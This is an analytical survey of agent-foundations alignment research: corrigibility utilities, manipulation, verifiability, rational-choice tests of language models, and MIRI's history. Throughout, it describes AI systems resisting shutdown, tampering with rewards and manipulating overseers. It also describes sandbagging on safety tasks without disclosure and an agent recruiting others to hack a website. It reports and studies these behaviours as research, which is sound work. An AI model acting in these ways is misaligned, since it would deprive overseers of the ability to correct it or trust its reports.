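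The paper therefore gives the system a list of utilities, as in Hausner's theorem, with obedience first and the task second. These preferences are "non-Archimedean", meaning that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience. The paper proves that a system with these preferences can satisfy the conditions for shutdown and still be useful.

However, this proposal has the same weakness as giving absolute priority to not deleting a file. If the system puts its chance of obeying future instructions first, it will sacrifice any amount of useful work to improve that chance slightly. Soares and colleagues had already warned that a system told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

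### Nayebi's ranked utilities

Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no single reward can meet all five desiderata in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, a system that shuts down earns nothing from then on, and it can tamper with its reward so that it always receives more than twice the largest genuine reward. Some catastrophic states also earn a positive reward, although people consider them bad. A system that maximises its total reward will avoid shutting down whenever it expects to earn something by continuing. It will also tamper with its reward if it can, and it will enter a catastrophic state if that is the only way to reach the largest reward.

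Nayebi's solution uses five utilities, ranked in this order:

1. **Deference:** The system gains by proposing an action and waiting for approval, and loses by acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch:** It loses if it changes the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** It gains if everything it says is true, and loses otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** It loses if it changes how achievable various other goals are.
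5. **The task:** It gains by doing its ordinary work well.

The system maximises a weighted sum of the five utilities, with weights far enough apart that a lower-ranked utility can't outweigh a higher-ranked one. For example, if the task utility is between −1 and 1 and any impact penalty is at least 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. By acting without approval instead of waiting, the system would lose 20 points for deference. It would gain at most 12 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for the task, a total of 19, so it waits.

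Nayebi's weighted sum is a single number, and it produces corrigible behaviour because it directly rewards waiting and telling the truth. The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out getting corrigible behaviour from a single number. Keeping the parts separate may still be useful, because people can check each one.

The guarantee allows for some error. With the weights above, if the learned utility is never wrong by more than 0.002 and the system's policy is within 0.002 of the best one, the chance that the system acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact in a single round is at most 3.2%. But the learned utility's error must stay within that limit for every possible history, and testing can usually show only that errors are small on average or in the cases tested.

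Corrigibility also doesn't ensure that people benefit. Suppose an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the person approves everything. A perfectly corrigible system will ask for approval, receive it and take the harmful action. To prove that the outcome isn't harmful on average, Nayebi assumes that the person switches the system off whenever its action looks worse than shutting down, and that shutting down at the start does no harm on average.

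The assumptions become more demanding when the system acts repeatedly. With a minimum impact penalty of 0.5, adjusting the weights is enough only if the system values each step at less than a fifth of the one before. For more patient systems, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards. This resembles the conflict Thornley describes between patience and shutdown. The proof that people benefit over many steps also requires the worst expected result at any step to be at least as good as the best possible result of a single step. Very few real tasks would meet this requirement.

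Finally, any system that this one builds must inherit the same five utilities. If an attacker changes them, the guarantee no longer applies, and no general method can determine whether the altered system will ever misbehave.

### Informing people and manipulating them

Nayebi's system can still influence the person whose approval it needs. It must tell the truth and have as little impact as possible, but if several messages meet these conditions, it chooses the one with the best expected result for the task. This becomes a problem if the task utility is wrong, because the system may then choose true statements that persuade the person not to correct it.

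Steven Byrnes develops this objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. A corrigible system must inform people without manipulating them, but people's goals are partly unsettled, and conversation changes them. Byrnes argues that nobody has found a principled way to distinguish good advice that changes someone's goals from manipulation that does so. We tend to say that someone was manipulated when their action came from another person's will instead of their own. But this treats a person's will as having no causes, when all our desires depend on our biology and surroundings. The distinction becomes less useful as a system gets better at predicting how each possible sentence will affect someone.

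Researchers have suggested several ways to draw the line or do without it. Max Harms proposes, as a stopgap, penalising any change in people's values compared with what they would be if the system did nothing. Harms admits that this would discourage harmless conversations about the history of philosophy, and Byrnes adds that even plain facts can change what people want. A better baseline might be what a person would conclude after unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. Byrnes considers this promising as a definition but doesn't know how to train a system to care about it.

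Another suggestion is that the system shouldn't aim at any particular change in what people want. This matches ordinary ideas about manipulation quite well. But a good teacher who notices that a student is confused looks for a better explanation, which means trying to change the student's beliefs, and beliefs are hard to separate from desires. Byrnes thinks that a system indifferent to whether people understood it would be bad at explaining anything new. Minimising the system's overall impact doesn't separate manipulation from good advice either, since good advice can change someone's life just as much.

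Jacob Cannell expects that an advanced system will have to learn to protect itself from manipulation, and could then apply the same idea to people. But a system that wants only paperclips has a fixed goal to protect, while people are often still working out what they want. Abram Demski has suggested identifying something as an agent when we can predict its results better than its steps. This test wouldn't detect manipulation, because someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips could still pursue them with ingenious, unpredictable plans.

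The most practical reply is to train systems on people's judgements about which conversations are acceptable, without defining manipulation. People use many concepts without exact boundaries, and can still agree that lying about what a button does is manipulation. Byrnes objects that a system with long-term goals might gradually change those judgements until people approved of its goals. The objection concerns possible future systems that learn and form motives somewhat as the human brain does, and Byrnes offers no view on language models. The risk is greatest when a system has a reason to look for gaps in the rule, which is the same problem Soares and colleagues found with penalties.

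Thornley's proposal avoids part of this difficulty by trying to remove the motive for manipulation. A system that won't sacrifice anything to change when it shuts down has no reason to work at persuading people not to press the button, even if nobody can define manipulation. It could still have reasons to change what people want from its work, because it still prefers some histories to others of the same length.

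## Checking whether a real system meets the conditions

A theorem about rational or corrigible systems applies to a real AI system only if the system meets the theorem's conditions. Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so people have to check whether the conditions hold, either by analysing the system's program or by testing what it does.

### What a program can decide about other programs

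A behavioural property of a program depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs. An example is never outputting a harmful command. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some properties that aren't behavioural are easy to check. For example, we can check whether a program has at most 100 internal states by counting them.

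The proof uses a result closely related to Turing's, that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program would ever output a harmful command. For any program M, we could write a wrapper that runs M, ignores its output, and outputs a harmful command if and only if M stops. Running the checker on the wrapper would then determine whether M stops, which no program can do for every M.

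*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program but doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular one. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is plainly harmless. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards.

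Many neural networks do a fixed amount of computing on an input of fixed size, so someone could in principle try every input. In practice there are too many, since an input of just 80 eight-bit characters has more than 10¹⁹² possible values. A more practical method is to add a filter, a second program that tests each output and replaces any that fails with a safe default. The combined system's outputs always pass the test, even if nobody understands the network. But someone still has to write a test that captures what people want, and a test of single outputs may miss harm that builds up when an agent runs in a loop. Melo and colleagues would also force such agents to stop after a limited number of steps.

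An exhaustive check requires a limit on the inputs as well as a guarantee that the program stops. For example, a program might take a number n, run another program M for n steps, and output a harmful command if M has stopped by then. This program always finishes, but deciding whether it ever outputs the command means deciding whether M ever stops.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that such limits only let people check one fixed system at a time, and that even this may take far too long. If the system can rewrite itself, Rice's theorem applies again, this time to whether rewriting preserves safety. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate. This seems too strong, because a system could be free to rewrite everything except its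 filter, and every version would then satisfy the judge. Gumbau Mezquita would say that such a system has given up some generality, so the disagreement is partly about what "general" means.

### How much communication agreement takes

Even a system that can be checked has to learn what people want. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) calculates how much communication this could take. The model has $N$ agents, some human and some AI, and $M$ tasks. Each task assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of affairs, and the agents start with different beliefs about which state is actual. They agree if, with high probability, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every task. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.05$, two people and an AI system that rate a plan's safety at 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 agree about it.

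Nayebi proves that in some cases, whatever method the agents use, the number of bits they must exchange is at least proportional to

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

Ten times as many tasks means ten times as much communication, and twice as many agents means four times as much. This is true even if the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and exchange honest messages without noise. Such agents can always reach agreement eventually. If $D$ is the largest number of states in any task and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, they need at most on the order of

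$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}$$

messages. $D$ can be enormous, since 50 independent yes-or-no facts already produce about 10¹⁵ states. For one natural class of methods, in which each bit of a message can change an agent's beliefs only gradually, the lower bound grows with $D$ too.

Agents with limited computing power may do much worse if they must learn by sampling, because they can miss rare events. If a harmful state comes up on average once in a million samples, a million random samples still have a 37% chance of missing it. Nayebi concludes that "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score without doing what people wanted, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough set of situations. This conclusion goes further than the bound, which concerns agents that sample without knowing where to look. Nayebi recommends concentrating on the situations where mistakes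 would be most dangerous and agreeing on a small set of values.

The lower bounds describe worst cases, so many real tasks may need far less communication. They also count tasks separately, although one shared principle might settle many tasks at once. Agreement doesn't guarantee alignment, because everyone could agree on a false estimate, or an AI system could share people's estimates but not act on them.

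### Three tests of rational choice

The preference axioms cover every conceivable lottery, but a tester can only ask finitely many questions. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing language models with theorems designed for finite sets of answers. Each theorem gives a condition that the answers meet exactly when some set of probabilities, some utility function, or both would explain them. If a model passes, no further test of the same answers can show that it is irrational in that sense. The tester can check the condition without knowing the right answers.

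The simplest test is to ask the system for the probabilities of related events, such as rain and no rain in Boston, and look for a Dutch book. The score is the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar staked. The assistant that priced two opposite tickets at 60 and 70 cents would score 0.15, because the bookmaker makes 30 cents on a total stake of two dollars, one on each ticket. A score of zero means the probabilities are consistent, though they may be badly wrong.

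The second test gives the model a budget to spend at different prices. Suppose an assistant has $12 to spend on apples and loaves of bread each week:

| | Apple price | Bread price | Choice | Cost of the other week's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 5 loaves | $9 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 apples, 2 loaves | $9 |

In week 1, the assistant could have bought the week 2 basket and had $3 left for more food. If it prefers more food to less, it must prefer the week 1 basket. But in week 2 it could have bought the week 1 basket and had $3 left, so it must also prefer the week 2 basket. No utility function that favours more food fits both choices. The assistant would have passed if it had bought 8 apples and 2 loaves in week 1, and 2 apples and 8 loaves in week 2, because each basket would have cost $18 in the other week.

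Sydney Afriat proved that choices pass this test, extended to longer chains of comparisons, exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains them. A common score measures how far we would have to shrink the budgets to remove the contradiction. Here they would have to shrink from $12 to $9, so the score is 9/12, or 0.75 out of 1.

Two budgets make a very weak test. An assistant that picked a random point on each budget line would contradict itself only if it bought more than four loaves in week 1 and more than four apples in week 2. Each has a probability of 1/3, so the assistant would pass eight times out of nine. A test's weakness matters when interpreting a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 had an average score above 0.997, higher than people in similar experiments. Andrews considers the study strong enough for its purposes, but notes that it used only two goods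 and relatively few budgets.

The third test checks whether a model's beliefs and preferences fit together. The model buys claims that pay out in different states of the world, such as "rain" and "sun". Suppose it makes these choices on the basis of the same forecast:

| | Price per $1 paid if it rains | Price per $1 paid if it's sunny | Budget | Payout if it rains | Payout if it's sunny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
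| Round 1 | $2 | $1 | $12 | $5 | $2 |
| Round 2 | $1 | $2 | $24 | $2 | $11 |

These choices pass the budget test, because the model couldn't have afforded its second portfolio in round 1. But in round 1 it bought more protection against rain than against sun, even though the rain protection cost twice as much. If it maximises expected utility and isn't risk-seeking, it must assign rain at least twice the probability of sun. By the same reasoning, its choice in round 2 implies that it assigns sun at least twice the probability of rain. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the general condition that rules out contradictions like this one. According to Andrews, nobody seems to have applied such a test to a language model yet.

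Andrews suggests also using the scores in training, as penalties for inconsistency. Training would still need other signals, because a model with terrible goals could pass all three tests. The penalties could also remove attitudes that people want. For example, the third test penalises a model that dislikes bets with unknown odds, although that dislike may be reasonable caution.

### Fitting utility functions to language models

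The best-known attempt to find a utility function in language models is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average:

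$$P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{v_A + v_B}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is an outcome's average utility, $v$ is the variance of its utility and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

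Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such preferences if asked directly. Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show the models actively resist such changes.

Their evidence for completeness is weaker than their evidence for transitivity. They treat a model's growing decisiveness as a sign that its preferences are becoming complete. But an agent with complete preferences can be indifferent between two options, and an agent with preferential gaps still has to answer "A" or "B". To find a gap, a tester would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model's choices stayed the same.

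Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested consistency more severely by using improved and worsened options. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and used a language model to write three better and three worse versions of each. They compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. If a model's preferences are consistent, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often.

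When the models compared two versions directly, they identified the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences were free of reversals. A reversal can create a cycle. For example, a model may prefer a better law to a slightly worse one, the worse law to a parrot, and the parrot to the better law.

The apparent conflict with the earlier results comes partly from differences between the tests. Most of the outcomes in a random triple are far apart in value, whereas Ajayi and colleagues deliberately compared close ones. A sequence also fails if any of its six steps goes the wrong way. If reversals were independent, a reversal rate of about 8% per step would produce a pass rate of 59.5%. A utility function may therefore describe a model's broad preferences well but be unreliable for close decisions.

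### Whether consistency rises with capability

Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency rose with capability across their 23 models. Ajayi and colleagues didn't find this in newer ones. The following table gives the percentage of sequences without reversals:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
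| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The medium-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and Llama 3.1, a much older model with 8 billion parameters, scored 60.0%. Letting a model reason before it answered helped in five of the six cases, and the smallest GPT model gained the most. With reasoning on, the average was 89% for outcomes about life and species but only 39% for those about personal freedom.

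A sequence also passes if the model's choices don't change at all. This isn't inconsistent, since saving a species may be better than saving a parrot however the description varies. But a model can then score well partly because its comparisons were easy, so the ranking of models needs some care. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 passed 80.1% of the time, but only 58.0% of its sequences had a statistically significant trend, so at least 22% passed without one.

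Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study whether a model's errors are consistent with one another. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, the error is systematic, which statisticians call bias. If its answers vary, some of the error is variance. They define "error-incoherence" as

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less systematic their errors were. This is partly because harder questions need more reasoning. But when a model answered the same question many times, its longer attempts were also less consistent than its shorter ones, with similar accuracy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly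 improved consistency, so reasoning doesn't simply make models erratic. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, and it supports the prediction only in part. If a model passes a programming test 90% of the time, its error of 0.10 is made up of 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. For a model that passes 10% of the time, it is 0.1. A better model can look more erratic because it succeeds more often. This doesn't explain the result about longer attempts, since longer and shorter attempts had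 similar accuracy.

Varied errors are also compatible with a consistent goal. A chess player who chooses at random between equally good moves still wants to win, and the preference axioms allow an indifferent agent to choose either option. Bias and variance were measured against the answer the researchers wanted, so they can't show whether a model was pursuing a different goal in several ways. Larger models were more consistent in broad comparisons, but not reliably so in close ones or on hard problems, which means this evidence shows no single relationship between capability and consistency.

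### How wording changes behaviour

All these tests assume that a model responds to the choice it faces and not to how the choice is described. Andrews notes that rewording a problem, or even reordering its words, may change a model's answer. He would therefore present each problem in several ways and count any disagreement between the answers as a violation. Mazeika and colleagues instead averaged over both orders of the options. Averaging makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent between the options, although it has responded only to their order.

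Assigning a model a role can have a similar effect. Andrews describes a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert or an economist, made its budget choices substantially less consistent. Andrews recommends testing consistency within one role at a time, since there is no obvious reason for different roles to share preferences. This is a sensible way to test a role, but it doesn't show whether the underlying model has preferences of its own.

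The stated purpose of a task could matter as well. Suppose a model completes 60% of coding tasks when the instructions describe them as AI capabilities research, but only 40% of matched tasks described as safety research, and its output doesn't mention that the work is worse.

People who think models have goals could attribute this gap to what the safety tasks involve, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. A model could consistently prefer not to help with that, and a utility function that accounts for the work's purpose would fit its behaviour. On this view, the framing gives the model relevant information.

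Sceptics can reply that a learned reaction to certain phrases would produce the same gap. They can also object that if every change of framing counted as a change of outcome, a utility function could fit any inconsistency, as with Allais's lotteries.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the label and the purpose independently. For example, researchers could describe a monitor-evasion task without calling it safety research, and describe a harmless data-cleaning task as safety research. It would be evidence of a preference if the model did worse whenever the purpose was objectionable, and evidence of sensitivity to wording if it did worse whenever the label appeared.

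Either way, such a gap would be a problem for anyone who infers a system's abilities from its performance, as people do when they measure goal-directedness or extract a world model. In this example, a tester who used only the safety framing would underestimate the model's ability by a third.

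## What the programme has delivered and whether its method is sound

Much of this research began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California. According to MIRI (2024), its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would mean greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, came to think this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. Ten years later it made "agent foundations", the mathematical study of what agents are and how they should reason, its main focus.

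### The 2014 agenda and its results

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, has goals that benefit people, and lets its programmers correct it. They chose problems that researchers could start on at once, that few others were studying, and that mattered for alignment in particular. They also wanted problems that people couldn't safely hand over to AI systems. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists a supporting paper on each of six areas:

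| Area | Question | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How should an agent learn about a world that contains it? | Infra-Bayesian physicalism offers an answer, but its method for finding other agents is still informal |
| Decision theory | How should an ideal agent choose? | Updateless decision theory handles some hard cases, but nobody has adapted it fully to limited agents |
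| Logical uncertainty | How should an agent judge claims it can't yet prove? | Logical induction meets an exact standard but is far too slow to use |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor more intelligent than itself? | The existing proofs need strong assumptions |
| Corrigibility | What would make a system accept correction? | Several designs work under restrictive conditions |
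| Value learning | How can a system learn what people value? | Behaviour alone can't reveal values without assumptions about people |

In 2016 MIRI gave the agenda its present title, to distinguish it from a second agenda on machine learning. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI said that the second agenda would take up about half of its research time, and promised news of a "major breakthrough in logical uncertainty", which was logical induction. Two years later, in *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant presented the older problems as consequences of a single fact, that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. They sorted the problems into decision theory, world-models, trust in successors, and the danger that parts of an agent will work against the whole.

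From 2017 to 2020 MIRI put most of its effort into engineering-heavy alignment research, while a small team continued to study agent foundations. Soares said in December 2020 that the engineering-heavy research had "largely failed". In 2024 MIRI wrote of the whole alignment field, including itself, that "not much progress has been made to date" relative to what was needed. By then its priorities were policy and public communication, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

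In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team, but as AI advanced they grew more pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Demski still had no funding more than a month later.

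MIRI's stated reason was about time, so it leaves open whether the research could eventually succeed. But the 2014 agenda aimed to reach theoretical understanding before anyone built very capable systems, and the research is well behind that goal. Soares and Fallenstein had warned that people might build superintelligent systems from methods that nobody understood well, and thought it unlikely that anyone could then align them.

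One reader of MIRI's 2024 announcement objected that its leaders were too pessimistic. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century similarly spent decades looking for the ether because they assumed absolute rest, and progress was quick once Einstein dropped that assumption. Slow progress by a few like-minded people is weak evidence that a problem can't be solved. But MIRI doubted that a solution would come soon, and slow progress gives no reason to expect that it will.

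In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy is fairly optimistic that the programme will lead to a solution, much less certain that the solution will arrive in time, and sure that most of the work lies ahead. Soares has argued that adding researchers to an alignment programme doesn't help much, but Kosoy thinks this one has many problems that people could work on in parallel.

### Who does the work now

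No single institution has replaced MIRI. Members of its former team planned to continue as independent researchers, and Demski has since been supported by grants and donations. ALTER, a research non-profit, announced a prize for work on Kosoy's agenda. Levine lists ways for mathematicians to enter the wider field, including the ILIAD conference on mathematical approaches to alignment and the mentoring programmes MATS and SPAR. Levine also lists funders, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK AI Security Institute, though they also support many other kinds of safety research.

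UK AISI's *Learning Theory* shows that a funder would still like guarantees about agents that could run on the hardware of leading AI companies, so that alignment proofs apply to real systems and not to "theoretical proxies". One of its open questions, which cites Kosoy, is whether an agent can favour simple hypotheses, as AIXI does, and still compute its best plan in a reasonable time.

No leading AI developer appears to have announced that it uses a theorem from this research to train or approve its models. Developers do employ people who contribute to the research, such as the Google DeepMind researchers who worked on the causal test for agents and the world-model theorems. The closest thing to an application is probably the shutdown training based on Thornley's proposal, which researchers have tried on two fairly small language models.

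### Why its defenders start with theory

Soares and Fallenstein argue that testing can't establish that a very capable system is safe, because such a system may find solutions its designers never imagined. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary search program meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. So designers need to understand exactly what problem a system is meant to solve, and why they should expect that system to solve it. Soares and Fallenstein thought researchers could work on the first question before anyone had built the system.

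Soares and Fallenstein give the example of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and a chess move doesn't. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal method, which is to draw a tree of every possible continuation and work backwards from the ends. No computer can search the whole tree, but people who understand the method can explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of understanding for general intelligence. The comparison makes their project look a little easier than it is, since chess has agreed rules for who has won, and much of the difficulty in alignment is that nobody has written such rules.

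Kosoy values proofs because they reduce trust in a design to trust in stated assumptions. Without a proof, people have to trust a chain of informal steps, any of which might be mistaken or depend on something nobody mentioned. The size of this advantage depends on how easy the assumptions are to check, which may require physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. Some of the theorems about corrigibility assume a bound on a learned utility function's error for every possible history, and checking that may be as hard as checking the system.

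Kosoy also argues that we can't learn from data alone how far a result extends to new domains, larger systems or different designs, but that we can by combining theory and experiment. For example, as agents mastered deeper goals, the errors in the world models extracted from them shrank at roughly the rate the theorem implies. The theorem and the measurements together give us better reason to expect this to continue at greater depths than the measurements alone.

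Kosoy also makes a bolder argument about aspects of agency that nobody understands. An AI system that lacks such an aspect is probably too weak to protect humanity from other systems. If a system has it, nobody knows how or why, so the system is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and an unexplained feature is likely to make designers miss it. On this view, every basic question about agents matters for safety. But much of the disagreement is about whether the target is that small, and engineers sometimes make things reliable before they fully understand them.

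### The dispute over experiments

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, goes further than Kosoy and says it's hard even to think of a relevant experiment. Altair wants to understand powerful agents that don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build just for an experiment, and thinks current models don't display the relevant phenomenon. Altair's view is that researchers already know the basic laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the rules by which networks learn, but need to understand what follows from them, and that more observations wouldn't help. Altair contrasts this with chemistry, where nobody could have worked out the true theory of matter from everyday experience.

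A reader who works outside AI safety replied to the essay that scientists often study things nobody has made yet, such as room-temperature superconductors, by experimenting on the materials they have. Researchers who study agents can study people, as well as AI models that are cheap and easy to question. The reader asks why a theory that makes no predictions about either would apply to the first powerful AI systems, which will presumably resemble them in some ways. Researchers also can't correct a mistaken theory if it makes no predictions about anything they can study now.

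This criticism is fair to Altair's position but less fair to the whole field. Researchers have tested whether language models' preferences form cycles, and a simulation can test whether the median voter theorem or some other rule makes a group behave like one agent. It is harder to say what a failed test would correct. If a language model reverses its preferences, it doesn't satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but the theorem remains true. The test can count against the separate claim that capable systems will come to satisfy the axioms. Researchers therefore need to state claims of this kind, because a system that falls outside their definitions and theorems can't refute them.

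The reader also argued that elegance is a poor guide to usefulness. People remember the mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger amount that never did. A defender replied that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that a few successes can justify a whole approach. The defender's examples of successful thinking from first principles were Galileo's idea of relative motion, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be a crystal without a repeating pattern. The reader answered that these ideas succeeded because experiments later refined them and eliminated their rivals.

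Both sides can accept all these examples, since they disagree mainly about when a theory has to be tested by experiment. Altair points out that physicists got the first nuclear reactions mostly right at the first attempt. But before the first reactor ran, they had measured how neutrons behave in uranium and graphite, and had built many smaller piles that couldn't sustain a reaction. That approach is closer to what a reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* recommended when it first appeared. The reader doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced AI, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

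Finally, trained networks may not be agents in the sense that the theorems require. The critic of Altair's essay observes that people resemble ideal agents in some respects but not others, and thinks that identifying those respects is perhaps the most important question in the field. Answering it seems to require data. Kosoy still thinks agents are worth studying because the dangers come from systems that model the world and make plans, whatever else AI systems may be.

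A recent incident gives this reply some support. Levine reports that in July 2026 an AI agent gave hundreds of other agents the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and they adopted it. Systems like these clearly pursue goals well enough to cause harm, but they could do so without the stable, complete preferences that many of the theorems assume.

### Whether agency resembles computation

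The theory of computation is Altair's best precedent for working without experiments. A computation is the same whether a person, a set of gears or a chip carries it out, so once Turing and others had found the right definition, mathematicians could learn a great deal about computation without checking anything further against the physical world. People designed fully general programming languages before they built fully general computers, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer. Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time, a century before Turing, could have developed the theory of computation if they had considered it urgent.

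Altair doesn't think that pure thought is always enough. Archimedes probably couldn't have discovered the theory, because although he knew people who could calculate, nothing in his experience would have suggested a computing machine. Altair claims that researchers today have enough experience of agents because they have lived among them for decades.

The critic replies that computation may be an exception, because few intuitive ideas have turned out to have a short, exact definition. Comparing agency to computation assumes that agency is one of those few. Even for computation, people need experience to tell when a result matters. For example, a proof that an algorithm runs in polynomial time is of little practical use if the constants are too large for it to finish in practice.

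Church and Turing started from different ideas about computability and picked out the same functions, which is much of the reason to believe that they had found something real. Definitions of agency still disagree about central cases. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo won't adapt if someone changes the rules after training, so under the causal test it isn't an agent on its own. Under Kosoy's measure it can be strongly goal-directed, because "it wants to win at Go" is a short description of what it does. The two definitions may capture different useful properties, but nobody has yet found the kind of agreement that made Turing's definition convincing.

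A defender can say it's too early to expect this. The primitive recursive functions also looked like a good definition of the calculable ones until Ackermann found a counterexample. That is a reason to keep looking, but logicians could all agree that Ackermann's function was calculable, because anyone could follow the instructions and calculate it. People who disagree about whether a thermostat or a frozen network is an agent have no similar way to settle it.

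### When AI systems can prove the theorems

*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes how large language models have begun to refute long-standing conjectures and to solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars. Such models should help a field that consists largely of definitions and theorems, and one has already helped to correct a theorem. In 2019 Andrew Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for programs like FairBot that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. In July 2026, while checking a list of open problems for Levine, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and a version of it now has a proof in Lean.

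Anthropic's model Fable wrote the list, about 200 pages of open problems, in one night while Levine slept. Sol then checked which were actually open, precisely stated and plausibly relevant to safety, and Levine used those to start a public collection. One problem is how long a proof two copies of such a program need before they cooperate. Another is how many experiments it takes to recover an agent's world model from samples of its behaviour. These are good questions, but both start from definitions that people had already found.

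Finding the definitions may be the harder part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls a theorem that the mathematician knew was true and straightforward to prove as soon as they thought of it. The difficulty was in sensing that something like it should exist and finding concepts that made it easy to express. Collas similarly regards theorems and proofs as a "residue" of mathematics and human understanding as its real product.

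Corrigibility shows why this matters for safety. Suppose someone defines a corrigible system as one that shuts down when told to and has no incentive to prevent the command. An automated prover could correctly prove that a system with Armstrong's utility indifference meets this definition. But the theorem would be misleading, however quickly it was proved, because the definition doesn't cover what the system builds, and the system might still build heavy machinery that ignores the shutdown button.

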